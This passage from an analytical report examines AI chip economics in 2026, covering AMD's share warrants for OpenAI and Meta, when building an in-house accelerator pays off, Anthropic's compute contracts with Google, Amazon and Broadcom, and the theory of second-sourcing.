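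Less is known about the other three customers. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a deal for up to 2 GW and up to $5 billion, which leaves both companies free to do less. Oracle's announcement included a disclaimer that its product plans were "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". Microsoft has not announced a quantity.

AMD's obligations are harder to establish. Its filings on OpenAI and Meta include the warrants but not the purchase agreements, so they omit the price of a chip, what a customer owes if it refuses delivery, and what AMD owes if it delivers late. AMD must issue the shares once a customer has met the conditions, and it agreed to register OpenAI's shares with the regulator so that OpenAI can sell them on the stock market.

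### How a warrant works as a rebate

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. At $0.01 each, all 160 million AMD shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million. OpenAI can avoid even this payment by accepting slightly fewer shares:

shares received = Y × (A − B) / A

Here Y is the number of shares OpenAI claims, A is their market price and B is $0.01. If AMD's shares trade at $200, OpenAI gives up 8,000 of its 160 million shares and pays no cash.

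The warrant therefore works like a discount on the chips, paid in shares:

rebate = (shares the customer can claim × share price) / amount spent on chips

At $200 a share, close to AMD's price when Meta signed, 160 million shares are worth $32 billion. If the customer spends $100 billion on its 6 GW, the rebate is 32%. The $100 billion is a rough figure, but Fortune (2026) gave it as the most the Meta deal could be worth. It also fits what AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, told analysts to expect from Meta: "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" (AMD, 2026).

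Under the actual terms, a customer could get a full rebate at a $200 share price only if AMD's shares had first been much higher. Both warrants release the shares in tranches, each of which depends on how many gigawatts the customer has bought and on AMD's share price reaching a target. That target rises to $600 for the last tranche. The customer must also meet technical and commercial conditions before it can claim the shares. OpenAI could buy all 6 GW and still not get the last tranche if AMD's shares never reached $600.

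AMD's shares closed at $466.84 on 2 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The table applies the same calculation to three share prices.

| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Rebate on $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $32 billion | 32% |
| $466.84 | $75 billion | 75% |
| $600 | $96 billion | 96% |

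So a customer that bought 6 GW just as the shares reached $600 would get almost all its money back. AMD's shareholders would still gain overall. AMD (2026) reports 1,632 million shares outstanding in June 2026, and a rise from $200 to $600 would make them worth about $650 billion more. Giving each of the two customers $96 billion of shares would offset less than a third of that gain.

The rebate on the first gigawatt depends on the size of the first tranche, which AMD blacked out in the published OpenAI warrant. If there were six equal tranches, the first would contain 26.7 million shares, worth $12.4 billion at the November price. If all 6 GW cost $100 billion, one gigawatt would cost $16.7 billion, and the rebate would be 75%. If the first tranche contained only a tenth of the shares, the rebate would be 45%. Either figure is much larger than the companies could have counted on when they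 signed, because AMD's share price has more than doubled since the Meta deal.

A customer can't rely on the warrant's value when it places an order. In the two trading days to 2 November, AMD's share price fell by almost a fifth, which took about $16 billion off the value of 160 million shares. A customer that wanted a guaranteed saving would do better with a lower price per chip. The warrant suits a customer that plans to buy a lot anyway and thinks its own orders will raise AMD's share price.

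OpenAI's warrant also expires in October 2030 and Meta's in February 2031, and each customer loses any shares it can't claim by then. To reach 6 GW in time, each would have to take about 1.5 GW a year, for a combined total of about 3 GW a year.

### How the warrants reduce AMD's revenue

AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes. US accounting rules similarly require a company that gives a customer shares, and gets nothing separate in return, to subtract their value from its revenue as it delivers the goods. The company generally uses the shares' value on the day it granted them, allowing for the chance that the customer never earns them.

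Suppose AMD valued a warrant at $100 a share on the day it signed, or $16 billion in total, and then billed the customer $100 billion for chips. It would report $84 billion of revenue. If the shares were worth $600 each when the customer claimed them, the customer would receive $96 billion of stock, but AMD's revenue would still be $84 billion.

AMD reports later changes in the warrants' value separately. In the third quarter of 2026, it recorded a $1.097 billion change in the value of its customer warrant liabilities (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). This was apparently a charge, since net income grew only 6% from the previous quarter while operating income grew 42%. AMD excludes this item from the adjusted profit figures it presents to investors, so those figures include the discount as AMD valued it at signing, but not the increase from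 AMD's rising share price.

The new shares also dilute existing shareholders' stakes. If OpenAI and Meta both claimed all their shares, each would own about 8% of AMD and existing shareholders would own 84%. The 10% stake reported in headlines is one customer's 160 million shares as a percentage of AMD's existing shares only.

### Is AMD paying for its own demand?

Critics see the warrants as vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its customers' purchases. The newsletter Filings Digest (2026) describes them this way. The critics worry that the arrangement is circular, because a customer's orders push up AMD's share price, which makes the shares AMD has promised that customer more valuable. AMD's own shareholders would then be funding some of the demand, and investors could mistake it for proof that customers want the chips at full price.

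*Filings Digest* is at most partly right that giving away shares instead of cutting prices protects AMD's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. AMD has to subtract the value of the shares from revenue, which lowers the margin just as a price cut would. Only later rises in the share price increase the rebate without lowering the margin.

AMD replies that the warrants reward success. Hu said the structure "tightly aligns AMD and Meta around execution and long-term value creation". In *Meta could end up owning 10% of AMD in new chip deal*, Su described Meta as "taking a big bet on AMD" and said the warrant let Meta share in the gains if AMD's shareholders did well. OpenAI also described its warrant as a way to align the companies' interests.

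AMD is right that this differs from an ordinary supplier loan. A supplier that lends to its customers can lose the money if they fail, as telephone equipment makers did after 2000. OpenAI and Meta get no shares until AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, so they have to fund it from other sources. If they then stop buying, AMD keeps the remaining shares.

The criticism is stronger for later purchases, because OpenAI can sell any shares it has claimed and spend the proceeds on more chips. Assuming six equal tranches and the November share price, the first tranche would pay for about three quarters of the second gigawatt. AMD's shareholders would then be paying for much of its sales growth. That could still be a good investment if OpenAI keeps buying without such large rebates, but we can't tell from sales under the current contract whether it will.

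AMD's cash investments matter less. A $5 billion stake in Anthropic would cover about 15% of 2 GW at $16.7 billion per gigawatt, and AMD would own shares in return. The $1 billion investment matters even less to Meta. Dina (2026) reports in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* that investors asked for about five times as many shares as Meta was offering, so Meta could have raised the money without AMD. Nvidia is also investing $3 billion in the same share sale.

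### What was running in late 2026

In November 2026 Su said that all five customers had their first Helios cabinets online and were running their latest models on them. A week earlier, AMD had said that Meta was still testing its first systems and would deploy more broadly "in the near future", according to Dina. So "online" doesn't necessarily mean that a cabinet is serving users.

On the stages of adoption used for the MI300X, all five are past a mere announcement, but none is known to have reached production with Helios:

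- **OpenAI** has a firm order for a large quantity and its first cabinets are running. It hasn't said whether they serve ChatGPT.
- **Meta** also has a firm order, and was testing its first cabinets in late October. It already uses older AMD chips in production, both for training and for its ranking and recommendation engines.
- **Anthropic** already used the MI355X and now has its first Helios cabinets, but its large deliveries begin in 2027.
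- **Oracle** intends to rent the chips out. Its first cabinets are running, though it is unclear how many of the planned 50,000 chips have arrived.
- **Microsoft** is running its first cabinets, but has announced no large order.

More deliveries were due in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were to start shipping Helios systems, according to Kovar.

### How many chips are in a gigawatt?

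The companies' announcements don't give the power use of a Helios cabinet. A reasonable assumption for such a cabinet is 200 kilowatts, or about 2.8 kilowatts for each accelerator and its share of the cabinet's CPUs, network and cooling equipment. One gigawatt would then supply 5,000 cabinets.

| Amount | Cabinets | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's first deployment (0.14 GW) | about 700 | 50,000 |
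| OpenAI's firm order (1 GW) | 5,000 | 360,000 |
| Anthropic's maximum (2 GW) | 10,000 | 720,000 |
| OpenAI's or Meta's maximum (6 GW) | 30,000 | 2.2 million |

If a cabinet used 150 kilowatts, one gigawatt would power 480,000 accelerators, and at 250 kilowatts it would power 288,000. Both numbers fall by about a sixth if the companies count the whole building's power and cooling adds 20% to what the cabinets use. Meta's custom chip should need less power, so Meta's first gigawatt may include more chips. Later purchases will be of newer models, such as the MI500 series, which may need more power per chip.

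As a rough check, $16.7 billion for 360,000 accelerators would be about $46,000 each, including a share of the cabinet. That is plausible for a newer and larger chip than the MI355X, which Epoch AI priced at $22,000 to $30,000 without a cabinet.

By this measure, OpenAI's firm order alone covers more accelerators than Omdia's estimate of all the MI300X chips AMD sold in 2024. The contracts are a large step for AMD even if the customers never exercise their options.

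### AMD's accelerator revenue in 2026

AMD's total revenue rose from $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.5 billion in the second and $13.4 billion in the third. Data-centre revenue, which includes server CPUs, was $8.5 billion in the third quarter, 97% more than a year earlier. The segment's operating profit rose from $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion.

AMD didn't publish a separate figure for accelerators. According to Eastmoney, the company said on its November call that data-centre AI revenue would overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. Accelerators must therefore have brought in less than half of the third quarter's $8.5 billion, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its closest matching quarter was at least 25 times as much, though that figure included networking.

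A second calculation gives a slightly lower limit. AMD's data-centre revenue was $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI attributed around $2 billion of it to accelerators, leaving about $2.3 billion for CPUs. Su said server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled since then. CPUs must therefore have brought in more than $4.6 billion, which leaves at most $3.9 billion for accelerators.

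Even $4.3 billion would pay for only about a quarter of a gigawatt, and part of it came from older chips. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter. If its other businesses stayed level, the data-centre segment would bring in about $12 billion, including a little over $6 billion from accelerators. AMD's accelerator sales to all customers in the second half of 2026 would then total well under 1 GW.

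In February, Su expected Meta to receive its first shares under the warrant in the second half of 2026, once AMD had shipped the first gigawatt. In its press release on the deal, AMD promised only that shipments towards that gigawatt would begin in 2026. The revenue figures make it unlikely that either Meta or OpenAI will receive shares before 2027.

The big increase should come in 2027, when customers plan to install roughly 3 GW of AMD's chips, or about 1.1 million accelerators. An analyst asked Su on the November call whether customers would have the land and financing for this. She said AMD had planned the increase with them and knew which data centres the chips would go to, Kovar reported. AMD didn't give a breakdown, but one gigawatt each for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic would account for nearly all of the 3 GW.

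AMD's revenue forecast implies a similar but slightly lower figure. The company expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, which would take it from about $52 billion to at least $94 billion. It expects over 80% of that to come from data centres, or about $75 billion. AMD also expects server CPU revenue to double, to perhaps $35 billion at the rate of recent quarters. The remaining $40 billion would equal sales of about 2.4 GW at $16.7 billion per gigawatt. AMD could reach 3 GW if it beat its minimum forecast or charged less per gigawatt, but it would also need enough parts, and management acknowledged on the call that demand already exceeded supply.

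## When does it pay to build a chip in-house, or to buy a rival's?

A company that designs its own accelerator avoids paying Nvidia's or AMD's profit margin, but it may have to spend a billion dollars before it has a chip it can use. It gets that money back only if it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Google and Amazon need that many, and both now also supply their chips to other AI developers, so a company can use a chip that a competitor paid to design. Anthropic relies heavily on such chips, and its filings for a stock-market listing show the terms.

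### How a company makes its own chip

The company's architects first decide what work the chip should do and simulate designs with different numbers of multipliers, amounts of memory and links between chips. Engineers then describe the circuits in a programming language for hardware and spend months testing the description, since mistakes are much cheaper to correct before manufacturing. Google, Amazon and Meta do most of this themselves.

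The next step, physical design, turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. Most companies hire a partner for this. Broadcom works on Google's TPU, Meta's MTIA and OpenAI's chip, while Marvell and the Taiwanese company Alchip have worked on Amazon's Trainium. The partner also provides circuits that few companies can design well, such as the high-speed links between chips. It often orders the chips from TSMC, arranges memory and packaging, and delivers tested parts. In 2025 The Information reported that Google was adding Taiwan's MediaTek as a partner, partly because MediaTek charged less per chip than Broadcom.

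Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. In a February 2025 story about OpenAI's chip, Reuters reported that a tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars and that the first chips take about six months to come back. If engineers then find a serious error, they have to correct the layout and wait again. The company also has to build servers around the chip and write its compiler and kernels.

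Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months, but that chip ran only inference and had no high-bandwidth memory. A modern accelerator usually takes two to three years from the first plans to volume production, so its architects have to predict what kinds of model will matter by then. Google and Amazon work on several generations at once, which lets them release new chips more often than every two years.

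### The break-even point

Reuters' industry sources put the cost of designing one version of an ambitious chip at $500 million, and said software and surrounding equipment could double that. A fixed cost of $1 billion is therefore a reasonable assumption. Suppose also that a merchant chip costs $30,000 and that the company can have its own chip made for $12,000. The number of its own chips it must use to recover the fixed cost is

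own chips needed = r × F / (P − r × c)

where F is the fixed cost, P the price of the merchant chip, c the unit cost of the company's own chip, and r the number of its own chips that replace one merchant chip.

If the two chips do the same amount of work, r is 1, each in-house chip saves $18,000, and the company breaks even at about 56,000 chips. If it takes 1.5 in-house chips to replace one merchant chip, the saving per merchant chip falls to $12,000. To break even, the company then has to replace about 83,000 merchant chips with 125,000 of its own. If r is 2.5, there is no saving, and the company can't recover the design cost at any volume.

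The unit cost of $12,000 is higher than Nvidia's because a company with its own design has to pay its partner's profit margin and usually orders fewer chips than Nvidia does. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after production costs, so a chip it sells for $30,000 costs roughly $7,500 to make.

The basic calculation leaves out several costs that can move the break-even point a long way:

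| Assumptions | Saving per merchant chip replaced | Own chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One own chip replaces one merchant chip | $18,000 | 56,000 |
| 1.5 own chips replace one | $12,000 | 125,000 |
| 1.5 replace one; one generation in three fails | $12,000 | 188,000 |
| 1.5 replace one; power and building included | $7,500 | 200,000 |
| 2.25 replace one, because the chip is late | $3,000 | 750,000 |

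The row for failed generations assumes that the company spends the full $1 billion on every design, including the one in three that fails. Each successful design then has to repay $1.5 billion. Spending an extra $500 million per design on software would raise the cost by the same amount.

Power matters because a company with slower chips needs more of them. An accelerator that draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, uses about $4,500 of electricity over five years at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Its share of the building might cost another $4,500. Adding this $9,000 to the cost of every chip of both kinds raises the break-even point from 125,000 chips to 200,000.

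Delay can be the most expensive problem. In the last row, the in-house chip arrives so late that Nvidia is selling a new chip that is 50% faster at the same price, and the company now needs 2.25 of its own chips to replace one of Nvidia's. If Nvidia instead cut its price from $30,000 to $20,000, the break-even point would rise by the same amount.

### Five programmes

The best comparison of chip volumes is still Omdia's for 2024, from the same Financial Times story as Omdia's MI300 estimates. The chips vary greatly in size and speed, so the counts don't show how much computing power each company had.

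| Company | Chip | Main uses | Evidence of volume | Setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Training and inference, for itself and others | About 1.5 million in 2024 (Omdia) | None on the scale of the others |
| Amazon | Trainium | Training and inference in its cloud | About 1.3 million in 2024, including the older Inferentia (Omdia) | Customers made little use of the first generation |
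| Meta | MTIA | Ranking posts and advertisements | About 1.5 million in 2024 (Omdia); "hundreds of thousands" in all (Meta, 2026) | Cancelled an inference chip in 2022 |
| Microsoft | Maia | Inference | About 200,000 in 2024 (Omdia) | Second generation at least six months late |
| OpenAI | First chip, with Broadcom | Inference at first | Plan for 10 GW by the end of 2029 | None announced |

Google is far past all the break-even points above. Its own services needed many chips from the start, so it could spread the cost of each generation over Search, YouTube, advertising and later Gemini. Many of the TPUs in Omdia's count were probably the small v5e, which has about a fifth of the H100's peak speed at 8 bits. Even if all 1.5 million were v5es, their combined peak speed would match that of about 300,000 H100s.

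Amazon took longer to find enough demand. In 2024 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents showing that customers' use of the first Trainium in 2023 was about 0.5% of their use of Nvidia's GPUs. By December 2025, Amazon had installed more than a million Trainium chips. Much of that growth came from Anthropic, in which Amazon had by then invested $8 billion. Project Rainier, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, alone had nearly 500,000 chips. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 2 GW of Trainium capacity in a deal that included an investment from Amazon. Amazon therefore got its volume from a few large AI developers that it helps fund, rather than from the thousands of ordinary cloud customers it first had in mind.

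Microsoft has had more trouble. It had designed most of its first accelerator, Maia 100, before the success of ChatGPT changed what the company needed, and it introduced the chip in November 2023. In June 2025 The Information reported that the next chip would be at least six months late because of design changes, a shortage of engineers and high staff turnover. Some of the changes added features that OpenAI had asked for. Microsoft introduced the chip, Maia 200, in January 2026 and said it gave 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company was then using.

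If that figure is right, Microsoft can do $30,000 worth of work for about $23,000. It would recover a fixed cost of $1 billion once Maia 200 replaced about 145,000 merchant chips. But Microsoft compared Maia with the hardware it already had, and Nvidia began selling Vera Rubin the same year, so the advantage may have been short-lived.

Meta cancelled its first inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing small-scale trial, according to Reuters, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. It then aimed for a more modest chip. The version of MTIA it introduced in 2024 used only about 90 watts and had less than a fifth of the H100's peak speed at 8 bits, but it was cheap to run and had plenty of memory for ranking models. Omdia's estimate of 1.5 million chips in one year is probably too high, since Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed hundreds of thousands. Even a few hundred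 thousand would be enough to recoup the lower design cost of a simple chip.

OpenAI has the least experience. Its October 2025 agreement with Broadcom was for racks drawing 10 GW in total, with the first due in the second half of 2026. The companies described it as a term sheet, which is usually a plan that precedes a binding contract. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, previously worked on the TPU at Google, and the company runs enough inference to use a very large number of chips. If the first version is late or slow, OpenAI can buy more chips from its other suppliers, but it would be paying for those as well as its own.

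### Why Google and Amazon still buy from Nvidia

Google and Amazon have successful chips of their own but still buy heavily from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or roughly $17 billion.

Google and Amazon still buy Nvidia GPUs in large part because they rent computers to other businesses. A customer with years of CUDA code wants Nvidia GPUs, and will go to Microsoft or Oracle if Google and Amazon don't have any. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud for Nvidia chips, even though Amazon would presumably have preferred to rent out its own Trainium chips. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, so its own research probably accounts for only a small part of its spending on GPUs.

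Supply is another reason to buy Nvidia systems as well. A cloud company has to reserve packaging and memory for its own chips well before it knows what demand will be. If it guesses too low, it can't quickly have more made, but it may be able to buy or rent Nvidia systems that someone else has already ordered. Having both also protects it if a generation of its own chip is bad.

Google and Amazon save money on the work they can move to their own chips. The two companies still pay Nvidia's price for chips to serve customers who insist on Nvidia, and they pass that cost on to those customers.

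### TPUs become a product

Until 2025, Google kept the TPU's cost advantage mostly for itself and its cloud customers. Then it began to allow the chips to be used outside its own data centres. Anthropic had said it might use a million TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of them directly from Broadcom, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, and rent the other 600,000 in Google's cloud. In December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, confirmed that Anthropic had placed the $10 billion order and another for $11 billion.

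Meta and Oracle followed. Meta already has some TPUs running in its own data centres, though in late 2025 it was reportedly discussing 2027 as the start date. Oracle will start renting TPUs out in 2027. OpenAI reportedly plans to buy TPUs too, which would give it chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google as well as its own.

SemiAnalysis's figures work out at about $25,000 for each TPU with its share of the rack, so suppose the chip alone costs $22,000. Suppose too that it does the same work as the $30,000 merchant chip in the earlier example, and that moving the software costs $20 million, as in the porting example. The buyer saves $8,000 a chip and recovers the porting cost after 2,500 chips. Designing its own chip would save a further $10,000 each, but with $1 billion of fixed costs, the buyer would need almost 100,000 chips before this became cheaper than buying the rival's. Between those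 two volumes, the rival's chip is the cheapest choice.

Anthropic and OpenAI both need far more than 100,000 chips. Anthropic bought TPUs anyway because it needed the computing power before it could have designed its own chip, and because a first design might well do worse than Google's eighth. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was in the early stages of considering its own chip.

Google has a strong reason to sell TPUs. If each sells for $22,000 and costs $12,000 to make, half a million extra TPUs would bring in $5 billion after production costs, enough to design several more generations. Selling them also lets Google place larger orders with TSMC and the memory makers. In late 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast production of 5 million TPUs in 2027, more than three times Omdia's estimate for 2024.

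Google gives up more by selling TPUs to Anthropic or OpenAI when chips are scarce, because each one it sells is one that its own researchers can't use. When TSMC can make as many as Google wants, the only drawback is that the sale gives a competitor some help.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's software for dividing Claude's work among Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs took "years of significant investment", according to the prospectus, quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In an April announcement, Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, but it has since committed more money to TPUs than to Trainium.

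Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of the total is due by the end of 2030. News reports in October gave much lower totals because Anthropic had left the overall figure blank in its first filing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the partial totals in that filing overlapped, so adding them up gave a wrong answer.

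Most of the $900.9 billion isn't spending on chips alone. Some of it pays for data centres and for power contracts that run for up to 20 years. The main agreements for computing capacity are these:

| Supplier | Amount | What Anthropic gets | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Cloud services and hosting | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
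| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Cloud services, including Trainium | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | Cloud services, on Nvidia chips | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion over five years | Leased TPU systems | A default can make much of the rent due at once |
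| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Nvidia-based capacity | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others | estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | More TPU capacity, for delivery in 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and deployment |

Sean (2026) gives the three cloud minimums in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* and calculates that they average about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The terms for SpaceXAI and the later TPUs come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

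These amounts are not all equally binding. The $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is a maximum. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, but either side can end the agreements once their initial periods finish in January and March 2027. The amount in the last row is not in Anthropic's own table of commitments, so it comes on top of the $900.9 billion.

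Anthropic's deals with Broadcom and Google may cover some of the same chips. Broadcom supplies the machines under its lease, but someone else has to provide the building and power, and Sean describes the Google contract as a hosting deal. If Google houses some of the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, Anthropic pays both companies for the same chips. Both payments would count toward its spending, but adding up the capacity in the two announcements would count those chips twice.

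Broadcom said in April that Anthropic "will access through Broadcom approximately 3.5 gigawatts" from 2027, as quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Broadcom described this as part of the "multiple gigawatts" in Anthropic's wider TPU agreement, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. According to Tom's Hardware, the 3.5 GW is in addition to about 1 GW in 2026. By September, 22V Research (2026) understood from Broadcom's call with investors that Anthropic's demand would be 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Anthropic's contract with AMD is small by comparison, at most 2 GW.

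If the $125.2 billion lease covers the original 3.5 GW, it costs about $36 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI describes an earlier purchase at a similar price, in which roughly $35 billion of debt paid for more than 1 GW of TPU systems. The lease would then cost about twice as much per gigawatt as AMD's chips, which cost roughly $16.7 billion per gigawatt, though it may include more equipment or cover more than 3.5 GW.

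Michael Parekh's estimate that Anthropic has tied about $400 billion to TPUs also seems reasonable. The contract with Google, the lease from Broadcom and the capacity for 2028 to 2031 add up to $372–397 billion. But that total assumes the whole Google contract is for TPUs, although Google also rents out Nvidia chips. It also includes an estimate that Anthropic doesn't count as a commitment.

### The price of flexibility

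Long contracts make computing cheaper, but Anthropic has to estimate its needs years ahead, and its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was too low. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic gave two main reasons. It used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it took a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

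The short-term computing accounted for $5.0 billion, about half, of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure that quarter. Anthropic didn't name the suppliers in its explanation, but the agreements with SpaceXAI, which began in May and have short initial terms, fit the description. If they account for most of the $5.0 billion, Anthropic was relying on Nvidia chips for its most urgent needs even after signing some of the largest contracts ever for TPUs and Trainium. Nvidia had sold so many chips that another company had spare ones to rent out. There was no comparable stock of TPUs, because Google and Broadcom build them mainly for customers who order in advance.

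Committing too early would also be risky. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company bases its plans on a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, according to EconoTimes. The $70.7 billion due in the next 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can pay those bills, but paying later ones depends on further growth.

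### Broadcom as supplier and lender

Leasing from Broadcom lets Anthropic get an in-house chip without designing it or paying for it up front. Anthropic pays rent for five years, and Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of the total rent, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. If the rent were an even $25 billion a year, the full loan would cover about 20 months.

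Anthropic can borrow this money only by giving Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, in place of a cash rent payment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to $1.56 billion if left unpaid for five years. Broadcom may also be able to convert the debt into Anthropic shares.

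Anthropic can afford its rent now, and it told investors it didn't expect to issue any notes before its stock-market listing. The loan is more useful as insurance against a temporary cash shortage. But it may not help in a serious crisis. KSL reports that certain defaults would make much of the remaining rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it.

Broadcom is also taking a large risk. It has promised, under certain conditions, to support much of the earlier $35 billion of debt if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI. In August it was talking to the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone about more than $60 billion of further borrowing to finance chips for Anthropic and others (Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*). *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to Broadcom at about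 39% of Broadcom's revenue. The equivalent figure for Google's parent, Alphabet, is about 4%, so Broadcom would find it much harder than Google to do without Anthropic.

Unlike AMD with its warrants, Broadcom could lose a lot of money if its customer failed. It could lease the returned TPUs to someone else, but few companies have the software to use them at that scale, and a crisis at Anthropic might well come when demand for all AI chips was falling.

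### Depending on a rival that owns shares

Google and Amazon are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and customers, and they also compete with it using their own models. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from how much capacity it orders. Companies have to disclose every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning isn't evidence that Google or Amazon has done either. The risk is still real, because Google decides how many TPUs to keep for Gemini, and Anthropic can't get a TPU designed by anyone else.

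Their investments in Anthropic give Google and Amazon a reason to treat it well. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion in its latest accounts, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. A 10% fall in the value of that holding would cost Amazon about $24 billion, while Anthropic's minimum payments average $11 billion a year. Holding back Trainium chips would be worthwhile only if Amazon gained a great deal from its own models. The balance is less clear for Google, because Gemini is a closer competitor to Claude than Amazon's models are, and Alphabet doesn't disclose the value of its stake.

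Neither Amazon nor Google can outvote Anthropic's management. Their shares are in a class that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as non-voting and held mainly by strategic partners. The agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit.

Amazon and Google have more influence through the conditions on their money. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches the computing capacity targets in their contracts. This rewards Anthropic for using more of Amazon's cloud and makes it costly to move work elsewhere. Google has offered up to $20 billion, partly tied to revenue targets, and can postpone some of it if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic would then go without that money just when its fixed payments had become harder to meet. Zinner notes that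 Anthropic has exceeded every revenue target so far.

Using several suppliers protects Anthropic's inference more than its research and training. If one cloud company had an outage or raised its prices, Anthropic could move inference to another, since Claude already runs on all four kinds of chip. Research and training are harder to move, and they take up most of its capacity. Less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

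Anthropic has separate contracts with Google and Broadcom, but both supply TPUs, and together they account for about 60% of the $401 billion in the first four rows of the table. A design fault in a TPU generation, or a decision by Google to design the next one only for Gemini, would affect both contracts.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on the cloud companies by leasing chips and putting them in data centres that other firms run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. Anthropic often signs for a building before choosing the chips, so it could fill a future site with TPUs, Trainium or GPUs, depending on price and supply. Google wouldn't host the TPUs in such a building, so it couldn't reassign them to Gemini in a shortage. But Anthropic would still need Google's compiler, and Google would still decide the design of the next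 TPU.

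## Does having a second supplier lower what buyers pay Nvidia?

Having a second supplier has probably helped the largest buyers somewhat, but more through investments and loan guarantees than through cheaper chips. Nvidia still sells its products for about four times what they cost to make, much as it did in 2024, although its biggest customers now have several alternatives. While chips are scarce, a customer gains little by threatening to leave, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else.

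### Why a seller might invite a competitor

Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini's *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) explains why a company like Intel would license its design to a competitor. Some buyers have to spend money before a product is any use to them, for example on software that runs on only one chip. Once they have spent it, the seller can raise the price. Buyers who foresee this may never adopt the product, and they have little reason to trust a promise of low prices unless a licensed competitor makes it believable.

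Suppose a chip is worth $60,000 to a buyer and costs $10,000 to make, but the buyer must first spend $30,000 per chip on software. Once the buyer has spent that money, a lone seller could charge almost $60,000, leaving the buyer with a loss of nearly $30,000. A buyer who foresees this won't adopt the chip. If the seller has already licensed the design to another manufacturer for a royalty of $15,000 a chip, competition should keep the price near $25,000. The buyer then comes out about $5,000 ahead and adopts the chip, and the seller earns $15,000 on each one, whoever makes it.

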